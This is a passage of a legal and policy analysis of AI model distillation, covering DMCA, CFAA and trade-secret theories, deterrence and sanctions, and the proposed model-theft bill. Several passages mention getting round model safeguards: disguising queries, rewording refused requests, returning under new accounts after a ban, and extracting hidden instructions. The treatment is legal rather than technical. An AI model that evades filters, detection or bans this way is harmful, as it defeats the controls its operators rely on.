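The Sixth Circuit reached a similar result for a different reason in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004). Lexmark's printers ran an electronic check that rejected other companies' toner cartridges, and Static Control sold a chip that satisfied it. The court held that the check did not control access to the printer's program, because anyone who owned the printer could read the program from its memory. It compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock. This reasoning is of limited help to a distiller, because people outside the company have no similar open access to a hosted model's weights.

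The Ninth Circuit rejected the infringement requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold Glider, a program that automatically played Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft. Blizzard's detection software, Warden, scanned players' computers and blocked those using such programs, so MDY altered Glider to avoid detection. The court held that Glider's users did not infringe copyright, but that MDY had still violated the ban on supplying circumvention tools. It inferred that Congress had created a new right to control access because section 1201(a), unlike section 1201(b), does not refer to the rights of a copyright owner.

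MDY v. Blizzard is the best precedent for AI companies in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. It concerned a remote service that tried to keep out unwanted automated users, and the court held that a circumvention claim doesn't require copyright infringement. But Blizzard still had to show that Warden, its bot-detection software, guarded a copyrighted work. The court found that Warden guarded the live game world that players experienced on Blizzard's server, which Blizzard's staff had designed, but not the game's code or its individual images and sounds, because every player had those on disk. A model's owner has no obvious equivalent to that game world, because its staff do not write the model's answers.

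EU law is closer to *Chamberlain*. The Copyright Directive of 2001 protects measures that prevent acts the rightholder has not authorised. In *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014), the Court of Justice limited this to acts that require a copyright holder's permission, such as copying a work. Collecting uncopyrighted answers does not require that permission. For computer programs, the Software Directive requires remedies only against people who distribute tools for defeating a program's protection or possess them for commercial purposes.

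### The scraping cases of 2025 and 2026

Judge Stein dismissed a section 1201 claim against OpenAI in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). The publisher Ziff Davis had alleged that OpenAI's crawler ignored the robots.txt files on Ziff Davis's websites, which list the pages that automated visitors are asked to leave alone. Stein compared the files to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn, and held that disregarding a request is not circumvention. He also refused to let Ziff Davis add allegations about how the industry treats such files. A terms-of-service clause that forbids distillation doesn't control access either, so to use section 1201, OpenAI would need a technical barrier that someone had defeated.

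Google and Reddit brought stronger claims because they relied on a working barrier, SearchGuard, which Google launched in January 2025 to keep automated programs away from its search results. SearchGuard sends unfamiliar visitors a small test in code, which an ordinary browser solves without the user noticing. SerpApi, a company that sells search results through its own API, allegedly made its programs look like human visitors and reused one solved test across many browsers. Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado, said in *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping* (2025) that SearchGuard protected other people's copyrighted content.

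Judge Gonzalez Rogers, in northern California, dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi on 20 July 2026. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) reports that she accepted that Google had adequately alleged circumvention. But many result pages contained nothing copyrighted, and she permanently dismissed the claims over those pages. Other pages included licensed pictures, but Google had not given facts showing that the pictures' owners had authorised the use of SearchGuard to protect them. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google amended its complaint and lost again in November, when the judge gave it until the end of the month to try again.

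The first problem would be worse for an AI company than it was for Google, because most of its model's output has no copyright. The company would avoid the second problem if the copyrighted work it relied on were its own software. If it relied on a news article that its model could repeat, it would need to show that the publisher had authorised the filter.

Eleven days after the first Google ruling, Judge Engelmayer in New York took a broader view of the same barrier, SearchGuard. Reddit, whose users' posts appear in Google's results, had sued SerpApi and Perplexity, an AI search company that used SerpApi's service. Reddit (2025) alleged that Perplexity's citations of Reddit rose forty-fold after Reddit told Perplexity to stop. SerpApi (2026) argued that SearchGuard could not be an access control because people could view the same pages freely. Engelmayer disagreed and compared SearchGuard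 to a door that uses facial recognition to admit a home's residents but not other visitors.

Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that Reddit succeeded where Google had failed because Reddit described agreements requiring Google to protect Reddit's content. The judge also found it plausible that copyright protects snippets of several sentences. He held that Perplexity could be liable for running the searches and SerpApi for supplying the tool, and that he did not need to resolve the appeals courts' disagreement about infringement. He dismissed the claim under section 1201(b) because SearchGuard does not control what people do with the content once they have it.

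Both judges were deciding whether the complaints could go forward, so they assumed the alleged facts were true. Even so, Whitford (2026), in *Reddit's US claims against Perplexity AI, scraper survive under DMCA reading*, notes that Engelmayer's reading could help plaintiffs in AI cases. That reading weakens the Copyright Office's view of IP rotation in particular, since routing requests through other computers was one of the methods Reddit complained about. An AI company could argue that its abuse-detection system also distinguishes welcome visitors from unwelcome ones, and that a distiller who disguises its traffic is doing what SerpApi did.

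This argument is stronger for a free chatbot website that blocks bots than for an API, which is built for programs to use. In either case, the company would have to identify a copyrighted work behind the barrier. The company would also gain little from section 1201(b), because an API has no copy control that stops a customer from saving the answers and training on them.

### The company and the audit group

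On the Copyright Office's reading, neither the rival company nor the university audit group violates section 1201 by sending 200,000 prompts from accounts with valid keys, by waiting out the rate limit, or by rewording refused requests.

To win against the company, the model's owner would have to persuade a court that its detection system or filters are access controls, that the model behind them is a copyrighted work, and that disguising queries is circumvention. None of these points depends on how the answers are used, so any reading of the law broad enough to cover the company would also cover the group. Auditors sometimes disguise their tests so that a developer can't recognise them and give them special treatment, and the detection system couldn't distinguish those tests from the company's queries.

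If a court treated safety filters as access controls, the group would be at greater risk than the company. The company can get most of what it wants by asking ordinary programming questions, but the group has to get past the filters to learn whether they work. Publishing the script that does this would also be risky, even for free, because of the ban on supplying tools. Gonzalez Rogers rejected SerpApi's argument that the ban covers only people who sell circumvention technology.

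An infringement requirement would protect both of them as long as they collected only uncopyrighted answers. If the group extracted hidden instructions, it could argue that its copying was fair use and so not infringement. That argument might not help in California, because the Ninth Circuit left open in the Glider case whether fair use is a defence to circumvention. The interoperability exception wouldn't help, because the group is not trying to make two programs work together.

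The company and the university would, however, face different penalties. Prosecutors could charge the company, which acts for profit, but not the university. The university might also escape civil damages if it had no reason to think it was breaking the law, though that would be hard to argue after a warning letter from the owner's lawyers. An independent audit organisation that is not an educational institution would not have this protection, even if it ran the same tests for free.

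## Is it hacking to return under a new account after a ban?

Someone who opens a new account after an AI company has personally banned them can violate the main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), even if they pay for every query. The CFAA suits model owners because they don't have to prove that a trade secret, contract or copyrighted work is involved. The statute concerns how a person got into a computer, not what they did with the information, so it can apply to an auditor who returns after a ban just as it can to someone who returns to distill the model.

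### What the statute forbids

Congress passed the first version in 1984 to protect a narrow range of government and financial computers. The Act now covers practically every computer connected to the internet. Three of its provisions, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, matter most here:

- Section 1030(a)(2) forbids intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or exceeding authorized access, and thereby obtaining information. To exceed authorized access is to use permitted access to get information one isn't entitled to get. The maximum sentence for a first offence is one year in prison. It rises to five if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private gain, obtained information worth more than $5,000, or was furthering another crime or a tort.
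- Section 1030(a)(4), the fraud provision, covers the same kinds of access by someone who intends to defraud and obtains something of value. It carries up to five years. It doesn't apply if the person obtained only the use of the computer and that use was worth no more than $5,000 in a year.
- Section 1030(g) lets victims sue within two years. A company usually has to show at least $5,000 of loss in one year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to the offence, and revenue lost because of an interruption of service.

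Congress never defined "authorization", and most of the important cases are about that word.

### Gates and purposes

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, took money to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed him to use the database only for police work. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorized access. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains Justice Barrett's distinction. A user who is allowed to open Folder Y doesn't break the law by opening it for a forbidden purpose, but could break it by getting into Folder X, which is closed to them. Justice Thomas, dissenting, compared Van Buren to someone who is allowed onto land for one purpose but enters it for another, which can be trespass.

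Under Barrett's "gates-up-or-down inquiry", the gate is up for people who may enter and down for everyone else. Kerr (2021) concludes in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* that breaking a promise online is not a crime under the CFAA. A customer who trains a rival model on answers they were allowed to request has broken a promise but hasn't passed a gate that was down.

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from accessing the service to build a competing product, which sounds more like a limit on access than a ban on using the answers. In footnote 8, Barrett left open whether a contract can block access or only technology can. But she also rejected the government's argument that a rule against using a database for the wrong purpose is a limit on access. The EFF, a digital rights group, infers that clever drafting won't easily turn a contract term into a limit on access,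 and it is probably right about terms that depend on purpose. OpenAI's exclusion of customers in China is a harder case, because it limits who may use the service at all.

EU law is similar on this point. A 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise access only where the intruder infringes a security measure, and its preamble states that breaking terms of service should not be a crime by itself.

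### Pages that anyone can open

hiQ, a data analytics company, copied public LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn told it to stop and blocked its programs. In the Ninth Circuit's *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the judges distinguished computers that are open to everyone from those that require permission, which a visitor may or may not have. They thought that the CFAA probably didn't apply to the public profiles, because a page that anyone can open has no gate to raise or lower.

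The ruling was preliminary, and a trial judge later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors had used false identities on the site. The companies settled in December 2022.

A chatbot that answers visitors without a login resembles a public LinkedIn profile, but an API does not, because the server checks a key with every request.

### Coming back after a letter

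The Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), better known as *Power Ventures*, is the closest precedent for a banned customer who returns. Power ran a website that combined people's accounts from several social networks. In December 2008 it began a promotion that sent messages through Facebook with its users' consent. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's IP address, but Power switched addresses and continued into January.

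Judge Graber held that Power arguably had permission until it received the letter, but not afterwards. She compared this to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. If the bank throws him out, having his friend's key doesn't entitle him to come back. She wrote that once the owner has expressly withdrawn permission, neither "technological gamesmanship" nor help from a third party is an excuse.

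Graber also wrote that breaking terms of use does not by itself count as hacking. Neither does getting around an IP block, because blocked users may not know about the block or may think a roommate's behaviour caused it. She did not decide what happens when a website's terms automatically withdraw permission from anyone who breaks them.

*Power Ventures* predates *Van Buren*, but in *hiQ* the Ninth Circuit still treated it as good law for systems that require permission. An AI company in California would therefore benefit from sending a distiller a letter that forbids all further access. An automatic email that closes one account is weaker because the customer may think they can open another. Distillers used fraudulent accounts to access Anthropic's models, so a notice sent to one of those accounts would be addressed to a fictitious customer. But Anthropic says it identified the laboratories,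 so it could write to them directly.

### The case for using the CFAA against distillers

Sokhansanj considers the CFAA a more promising basis for suing mass distillers than trade-secret law. He argues that distillers break the law most clearly when they get around an owner's safeguards, not when they learn from its model's answers. AI companies often cut off accounts that seem to be distilling. A distiller that returns using false accounts, misrepresented credentials or proxies that hide where its requests come from could face civil and even criminal liability. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also thinks campaigns that use thousands of fraudulent accounts to defeat access controls likely violate the CFAA, but it warns that prosecutions of people in China often can't be enforced.

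This approach has an advantage over the trade-secret theory because it gives owners a remedy for deception without giving them rights over their models' output. But Sokhansanj's main example, *United States v. Cuomo*, resembles distillation less than it first appears to.

Guy Cuomo helped run a business that found out where debtors worked and sold the information for about $90 a person. His staff started unemployment claims in the debtors' names on New York State's website, because a claimant who began an application could see their most recent employer. The staff disguised the firm's IP address after states blocked it, and looked up the answers to security questions in a commercial database after states added them. Cuomo received 45 months in prison, 24 of them for identity theft.

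In *USA v. Cuomo*, Cuomo argued that the site had no gate because anyone could open an account with a name and an email address. Judge Kearse (2025) rejected the argument because users also had to enter a valid social security number and address to reach the employment records, and Cuomo had entered other people's. She did not have to decide whether a contract could be a gate, since this gate was built into the software.

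### Is a sign-up page a gate?

An AI company's ordinary sign-up page resembles the first step on New York's website more than the second. The API requires a key, but the company gives one to almost anyone with an email address, a phone number and a payment card. A distiller who invents a name also gets answers that any other customer could buy, whereas Cuomo got private records about particular people. A check that only some people can pass is closer to Cuomo's case. For example, if a distiller forged university credentials to get an education account, a court could more easily find that the distiller had bypassed a gate.

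The owner could reply that it gave permission to the person named on the form, who doesn't exist. Two older cases suggest that a false name doesn't always cancel permission. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to open fake accounts on job websites to test them for discrimination, and a federal judge in Washington, D.C., held that breaking the sites' terms in this way would not violate the CFAA. In *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004), which concerned a similar statute on stored email, the Ninth Circuit held that only some deceptions cancel consent. Someone who enters a house by posing as a meter reader is a trespasser, but a restaurant critic who poses as an ordinary diner is not.

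A distiller who signs up under a false name and pays the normal price is more like the restaurant critic. The company meant to sell answers and did, even if it would have refused this buyer had it known who they were. A ban changes this, because a critic whom the restaurant has thrown out can't return in disguise and claim that it consented. Sokhansanj's argument is therefore strong against distillers who return after a clear ban and much weaker against those who only lied when signing up.

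The fraud provision might cover some of the others. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the wire-fraud convictions of a contractor that had lied about its suppliers to win public painting work, even though the state got the repairs it paid for. A court could similarly find that a distiller that lied to obtain answers from a rival's model committed fraud, even if it paid in full. Prosecutors would still have to prove unauthorized access, so *Kousisis* wouldn't help them if the distiller's permission was valid despite the false name.

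The $5,000 exclusion also matters less for large campaigns. At two cents an answer, 200,000 answers are worth $4,000, but the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax would be worth $260,000.

### What has the owner lost?

A model owner that was paid for every answer can still have a loss under the CFAA. In *Power Ventures*, the court counted the hours Facebook's employees spent investigating and responding toward that loss. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, 50 hours would meet the $5,000 threshold.

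The owner has the better argument about the threshold, because the statute's definition of loss expressly includes the cost of responding to an offence. A distiller could object that Barrett, in *Van Buren*, described the losses covered by the statute as "technological harms", such as corrupted files, and that paid queries don't corrupt anything.

An AI company probably can't recover sales lost to a competing model, because those losses don't result from an interruption of service. According to *CFAA Double Feature* (2016), an article that the law firm Proskauer later updated, Facebook eventually received almost $80,000 for the period after its letter to Power, including the cost of blocking Power and negotiating with it. The company might likewise recover its investigators' wages, but not the value of what the rival's model learned. An injunction would be worth more, since it could forbid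 the rival from returning.

California's computer crime law, section 502 of its Penal Code, may reach further than the federal law. It applies to people who knowingly access a computer and take data without permission, and the Ninth Circuit noted that it doesn't require the access itself to be unauthorized. In *Power Ventures*, though, the court reached the same result under both laws.

### The suspended researcher

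Suppose an AI company suspends both the rival company and the university audit group halfway through their 200,000 queries, and tells each in writing that it may not use the service again. The rival opens 20 accounts under false names. A member of the audit group opens one with a different payment card and phone number. Under *Power Ventures*, both have probably accessed a computer without authorization.

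The group can't rely on its good purpose as an excuse for returning after the ban. Project DISCO, a technology policy site, notes that Barrett found no limit in the statute based on why a person wanted the information. That reasoning protects the group before the ban, because the owner can't make the research a crime simply by disapproving of it.

Borrowing a colleague's account can be just as risky, even though most courts don't regard using a valid password as circumvention under section 1201. In the second *United States v. Nosal* decision (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a former employee acted without authorization when he used current employees' logins. Like the friend with the key in Graber's bank example, the colleague can't override the owner's ban. By contrast, the Third Circuit ruled in 2025 for two women who had shared a login against their employer's rules, explaining that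 the gates were "up" for both of them, as quoted by Proskauer. Two auditors in good standing who share a key may therefore breach the owner's terms without violating the CFAA, but a suspended auditor can't safely use that key. A suspended auditor also can't blame a program that signs in for them, because the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that the person behind an AI agent does the accessing, not the agent, according to Mike Masnick on the news site Techdirt.

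Some differences between the rival and the group do matter in law. The rival acts for commercial advantage, which raises the maximum sentence under section 1030(a)(2) from one year to five. The group faces the five-year maximum only if another aggravating factor applies, such as information worth more than $5,000. The wording of the ban also matters, because if the rival received a lawyer's letter and the group only an automatic notice about one account, the group could more plausibly say that it didn't know it was unwelcome. A rival that received the same notice could make the same argument.

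The owner's loss may still be the same in both cases, because its engineers have to investigate before they know who is behind an account. The CFAA has no exemption for universities, and the Justice Department's policy on charging security researchers doesn't bind a company that sues. *Power Ventures* doesn't require the company to have a good reason for its ban. If the company sent the letter because the group's first results were embarrassing, the group would take the same legal risk by coming back to finish the audit.

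## Does the law deter extraction, and whom would new laws catch?

Existing US law gives a Chinese company little reason to stop distilling American models, because an American court would struggle to make the company pay. The White House has therefore threatened sanctions, and a bill before Congress would create a public blacklist of extractors. As introduced, the bill could also cover a European university that trained a small model on a chatbot's answers.

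### What deterrence needs

A law deters a company if the penalty it expects is larger than what it stands to gain. Let d be the chance that a model's owner detects the extraction, a the chance that the owner can then tell who did it, and r the chance that a court or agency can reach that company. If the penalty is S and the gain is G, the law deters the company only when

d × a × r × S > G

Suppose owners detect half of all campaigns, identify the company behind half of those, and can make one identified company in ten pay. Then the chance that a company pays, d × a × r, is 0.025, and the penalty must be more than 40 times the gain to deter it. American civil awards are rarely that large. In a trade-secret case, a court can at most triple the damages. If the damages equal the gain, tripling them deters only a company that thinks its chance of paying is above one in three. Contract damages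 have no multiplier, and Anthropic's terms could limit them to a year's fees.

Distillers are hard to detect because they spread their questions across many accounts. The exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged fewer than 700 per account, which a busy ordinary customer could easily send. A distiller can also divide its questions among several companies' models, so no single owner sees the whole pattern. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that they share little about distillation because they aren't sure how much antitrust law lets competitors tell one another. The antitrust agencies settled a similar doubt about sharing cybersecurity information with a policy statement in 2014, and Congress passed a legal protection a year later. Just Security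 wants the agencies and Congress to do the same for distillation.

Once an owner has detected a campaign, its legal options depend heavily on how the distiller got the answers. A foreign company that opened its own false accounts is the easiest to sue because it accepted the terms of service. If it returned after a written ban, it probably violated the anti-hacking statute too. But the United States has no extradition treaty with China, and Chinese courts don't have to enforce American judgments. A company such as Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, has more to lose in an American court than one with no business in the United States.

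A company that buys access from a reseller is harder to catch. The owner's records lead to the reseller, and the company may never have accepted the terms. The company could argue under the anti-hacking statute that the reseller's working key gave it permission, unless the owner had already banned the company itself. The owner could still accuse the company of inducing the reseller's breach, but the evidence would be in the files of two foreign businesses.

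Someone who trains on a file of a model's answers that a stranger collected faces the least legal risk, because only trade-secret law could still apply and ordinary answers probably aren't secret. A cautious distiller could secretly pay a contractor to collect the answers and post them online, and the model's owner would struggle to prove the two were connected.

The law works much better against people in the United States. The university audit group in the running example publishes its methods under its own name, so d, a and r are all close to 1, and it makes no money from the audit. A penalty far too small to deter a company in Hangzhou could therefore be enough to stop the group.

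### How much a distiller gains

The size of the penalty also depends on G, whose value is disputed. The three US security agencies see distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, while Toner and Sokhansanj think it matters less. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, has also argued that distillation explains less of these companies' progress than the accusations imply.

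In April 2026 the White House's science office took a position between these in a memorandum, NSTM-4. The office conceded that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reported. But it warned that they can seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, and that distillers can strip the original's safety protections.

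Some of this disagreement is about different kinds of gain, technical and commercial. A distiller still needs chips, engineers and a base model of its own, so the technical gain may be modest. But the commercial gain could be large if customers accept a slightly worse model at a much lower price.

With the chances assumed above, deterring a distiller that gains $5 million would take a penalty of more than $200 million, and deterring one that gains $100 million would take more than $4 billion. No private lawsuit over a model's answers is likely to produce the larger sum, so if distillation is that valuable, deterrence would depend on government sanctions. If the gain is closer to $5 million, owners might do better to make extraction more expensive, for example by checking identities and closing accounts sooner. That would lower G without any new law, but it would also hinder auditors.

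### Has anyone stopped?

The accusations made since February show no sign that the accused companies are holding back. Anthropic said that the Alibaba campaign began on 22 April, the day a House committee approved the bill on model theft and the day before the White House issued NSTM-4. Johnson reported that in July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, five months after Anthropic had publicly accused it of distilling Claude. In September the security agencies were still describing "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" tactics, as quoted in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026).

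This evidence has weaknesses. It comes from the companies that lose business to distillers and from a government that sides with them, and China rejects it. Model owners are also looking harder for extraction than they did a year ago, so they may be finding cases that would previously have gone unnoticed. And no report would include a company that quietly gave up distillation.

The record also mostly shows the effect of accusations rather than penalties, because the US government does not appear to have punished a company for distillation. In October, AEI's *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* (2026) was still urging the administration to use its existing tools. On 15 November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) called for export sanctions on the Chinese laboratories involved. Public naming alone seems to have achieved little, but we can't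 infer from this what sanctions would do.

### What the White House has promised

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments on 23 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. He blamed "industrial-scale" campaigns on foreign entities based mainly in China, but the memorandum named no company, as Defense One (2026) noted. It made four commitments:

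- to tell American AI companies what the government knows about the distillers and their tactics
- to help those companies coordinate with one another
- to develop best practices for detecting and stopping large campaigns
- to "explore a range of measures" for holding foreign actors accountable

Three of the four promises concern detection and defence, and the last is only to explore options. The memorandum is a non-binding policy statement, and no sanctions came with it, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Just Security cites reports that a day later the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. In June President Trump signed another memorandum, NSPM-11, which directs the military and intelligence agencies to protect leading models from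 Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accuses Washington of inconsistency for calling it fair use when American laboratories train on the world's writing, but a malicious attack when Chinese laboratories train on American models' outputs. This is a good objection to calling distillation theft, but a weaker one to punishing people who opened thousands of accounts under false names, since that would be deceptive whatever they did with the answers.

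The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bill that members of both parties proposed in October, also concentrates on defence. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidance on distillation attacks and would bring companies together on defensive cybersecurity (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor argued that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. Guidance could raise d and a, but it would not raise S. Its effect on auditors would depend on what NIST told companies to look for. If NIST listed bulk, repetitive prompts as a sign of attack, more companies would block audits.

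### The sanctions that already exist

The US government can already punish a foreign distiller without going to court. The Commerce Department keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations it believes are acting against US national security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send a listed company American goods, software or technology covered by the export rules needs a licence, which Commerce usually refuses.

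Blacklisting can reach a Chinese company without a Chinese court because it works through American suppliers. But it would hurt an AI company mainly by cutting off its chip supply, so it matters less to one that already couldn't buy the best chips. It also doesn't clearly stop the company from buying a model's answers, since Commerce has generally treated remote use of software as a service, not an export. Commerce blacklisted Zhipu, now called Z.AI, in January 2025 for helping China's military. The security agencies still named it as a distiller in September 2026, though their allegations go back to late 2024, before the listing.

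The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allows harsher measures. Once the president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, he can freeze a company's American property and forbid Americans to deal with it. Just Security recommends starting with the Entity List and moving towards these blocking sanctions if distillation continues. It acknowledges that they would disrupt American businesses, including those with products built on Chinese models with downloadable weights. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as one such model. Sanctions on Moonshot could stop Americans from paying it, but could not remove the copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

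A third measure, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, became law in January 2023. It requires the president to report each year on foreigners who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets, if the theft poses a significant threat to national security or the economy. The president must then impose at least five sanctions from a list on each company in the report, unless he grants a waiver.

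This law's phrase "benefited from" could cover a company that trained on answers somebody else had collected. The law would still require a trade secret, which is the weakest part of any case about distillation. A president might interpret that requirement loosely, and a Chinese company might not bother to challenge him in an American court. But he would then be applying a theory of secrecy that no judge has accepted for a model's ordinary answers, and American companies could use it to sue each other.

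### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April 2026. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43 to 0. The Lobby's tracking page for the bill, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), lists no vote by the full House.

In June Huizenga tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the April bill's definitions but puts the Commerce Department in charge instead of the State Department. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the House had passed its defence bill by mid-October and a Senate committee had passed another. It is unclear whether the model-theft text survived.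 In the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of the amendments debated on the floor, Huizenga's entry is about sharing missile technology with Britain and Australia. In mid-November Hansen was still asking Congress to pass the bill, so it had not become law by then.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) summarises the committee's version, which still targets foreigners who illicitly access a model's technical characteristics to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. That version would also require Commerce to share information about threats with the models' owners, whereas Huizenga's text only set up a way for owners to inform Commerce. The details below are from the text he introduced in April and offered again in June.

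**What counts as an attack.** The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also do at least one of these things:

- get around technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
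- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- break terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model

The bill doesn't define "capabilities". Its opening statement gives model weights and architectures as examples, and distillers obtain neither. But the rest of the definition is clearly about distillation, so a company probably couldn't escape the bill by pointing out the mismatch. The definition is also written for an extractor who sends queries, so it arguably leaves out a thief who breaks into a server and copies the weights, and it seems to leave out someone who trains on data that someone else collected.

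**Terms of service.** In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court left open whether a contract can make access unauthorized under the anti-hacking statute. Under the bill it could, because the bill lists contractual access controls alongside technical ones. Breaching a contractual ban on training would also be enough by itself to violate the bill, even if the customer gave a real name and paid in full.

Because companies' training bans differ, the same research project could count as an attack on one company's model but not on another's. A company could also widen the reach of federal sanctions by changing the training ban on its website.

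Under the bill, an agency could infer the purpose of the querying from the "totality of circumstances", including the volume, structure and timing of the queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and any match in timing with the development of another model. Such a match is good evidence against a company about to release a model. The other signs, which Anthropic also uses, fit the audit group nearly as well as the rival company.

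Some inference is unavoidable, but the bill sets no standard of proof and gives the accused no chance to reply before the government publicly names them.

Under the bill, training is not an attack if it complies with the owner's terms, falls within a "permitted exception" or has the owner's express authorisation. The bill calls such training a legitimate research method. But it leaves authorisation to the owner, who could grant it to a friendly laboratory and refuse it to a critical one. The bill also doesn't specify whether a "permitted exception" has to come from the contract or could come from another law.

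**Entity of concern.** The bill's penalties apply to an "entity of concern", which must be a foreign person or organisation that meets any one of three tests:

- it is located or has its headquarters, or its parent's headquarters, in China, Russia or another country that the government designates
- it operates under the direction or control of such an organisation
- it is conducting or attempting a model extraction attack on an American-owned model

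The word "or" joins the tests, so a foreigner anywhere who carries out an attack appears to qualify, even without any connection to China or Russia. This seems inconsistent with the bill's stated purpose of stopping "foreign adversaries". The test about direction and control already covers Chinese front companies in places like Singapore, so the test for foreigners mainly adds people and companies with no connection to an adversary.

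### What would happen to an extractor

The government would have 180 days after the bill became law to identify which entities of concern had carried out attacks. It would publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" for up to five years. The bill also covers foreign businesses that knowingly sell accounts to entities of concern to get around an owner's location restrictions. This closes part of the gap for resold accounts, but the provision would not cover American resellers.

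A committee of officials would then have to vote on adding extractors to the Entity List within 210 days of the bill becoming law. The vote would cover only attacks that happen after the assessment is complete. If the assessment took the full 180 days, that would be at most 30 days of attacks. The vote would not cover the 2026 campaigns, although Commerce could still list the companies responsible under its existing powers.

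The president could also freeze the property of any entity the assessment identified, including for past attacks. Violating those sanctions carries up to 20 years in prison, but the penalty is for dealing with a blocked entity, not for extraction. An American cloud provider that kept serving a blocked laboratory would risk prosecution more directly than the laboratory's engineers.

Under the bill, the president "may" impose these sanctions but does not have to. Just Security considers this a strength because he can withhold them if a company stops distilling, whereas mandatory sanctions would give him nothing to bargain with. This works only if companies believe he might impose them, and Just Security calls the disappointing history of US responses to Chinese intellectual property theft a "fair warning".

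CBO expects the bill to affect very few additional people and entities. It estimates a cost of $35 million up to 2031, including staff equivalent to five full-time employees. A short list would make sense if six large companies are responsible for most of the problem. But CBO was estimating budgets and fines, and did not estimate how many foreign researchers would avoid a project for fear that the bill applied to it.

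### The audit group in the United States and in Europe

If the audit group only measures how often a model fails, the bill shouldn't apply to it, because the group isn't extracting the model's capabilities to build another one. This is true even if it used false accounts. An official could still mistake 200,000 repetitive queries for extraction. The group could reduce that risk by keeping a research plan written before it started.

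The harm detector is different because it is a model. If the group collected answers through Google's consumer app and trained the detector on them, in breach of Google's general terms, that could meet the definition of an attack. The group could object that a program that labels harmful text doesn't reproduce any of Gemini's capabilities. That argument is stronger if people, rather than Gemini, wrote the labels.

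In the United States, the group would still escape the bill's penalties, which apply only to foreigners. A member from abroad might be less safe, because the bill defines a foreign person as anyone who isn't a "United States person" but doesn't define that phrase. American laws differ on whether it includes a foreign student living in the country. The owner could also mistake the group's queries for a foreign company's and report them to Commerce under the bill's information-sharing scheme.

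If the same group worked at a Dutch university, it would be foreign, and training the detector in breach of Google's terms could make it an entity of concern. The US government could then put the university on the same public list as DeepSeek, vote on blacklisting it and freeze its American assets. It is very unlikely to do so over a small detector, but the university's lawyers would have to advise on what the bill allows, and they couldn't promise that officials wouldn't use these powers.

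The group could avoid most of this by choosing its supplier carefully. If it used OpenAI's API under the May 2025 agreement and kept the detector private, its training would comply with the terms, and the exclusion would protect it. If it released the detector to other safety researchers, OpenAI's exception for classifiers would no longer apply. The university's exposure to US sanctions could then depend on whether a free harm detector competes with OpenAI.

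### Should the definition be narrower?

The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill but wants changes, which Maldonado sets out in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*. It wants Congress to define the offence as intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction, so that federal sanctions don't depend on a private contract. It also wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence against everyone it lists, and the bill to explicitly protect open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing.

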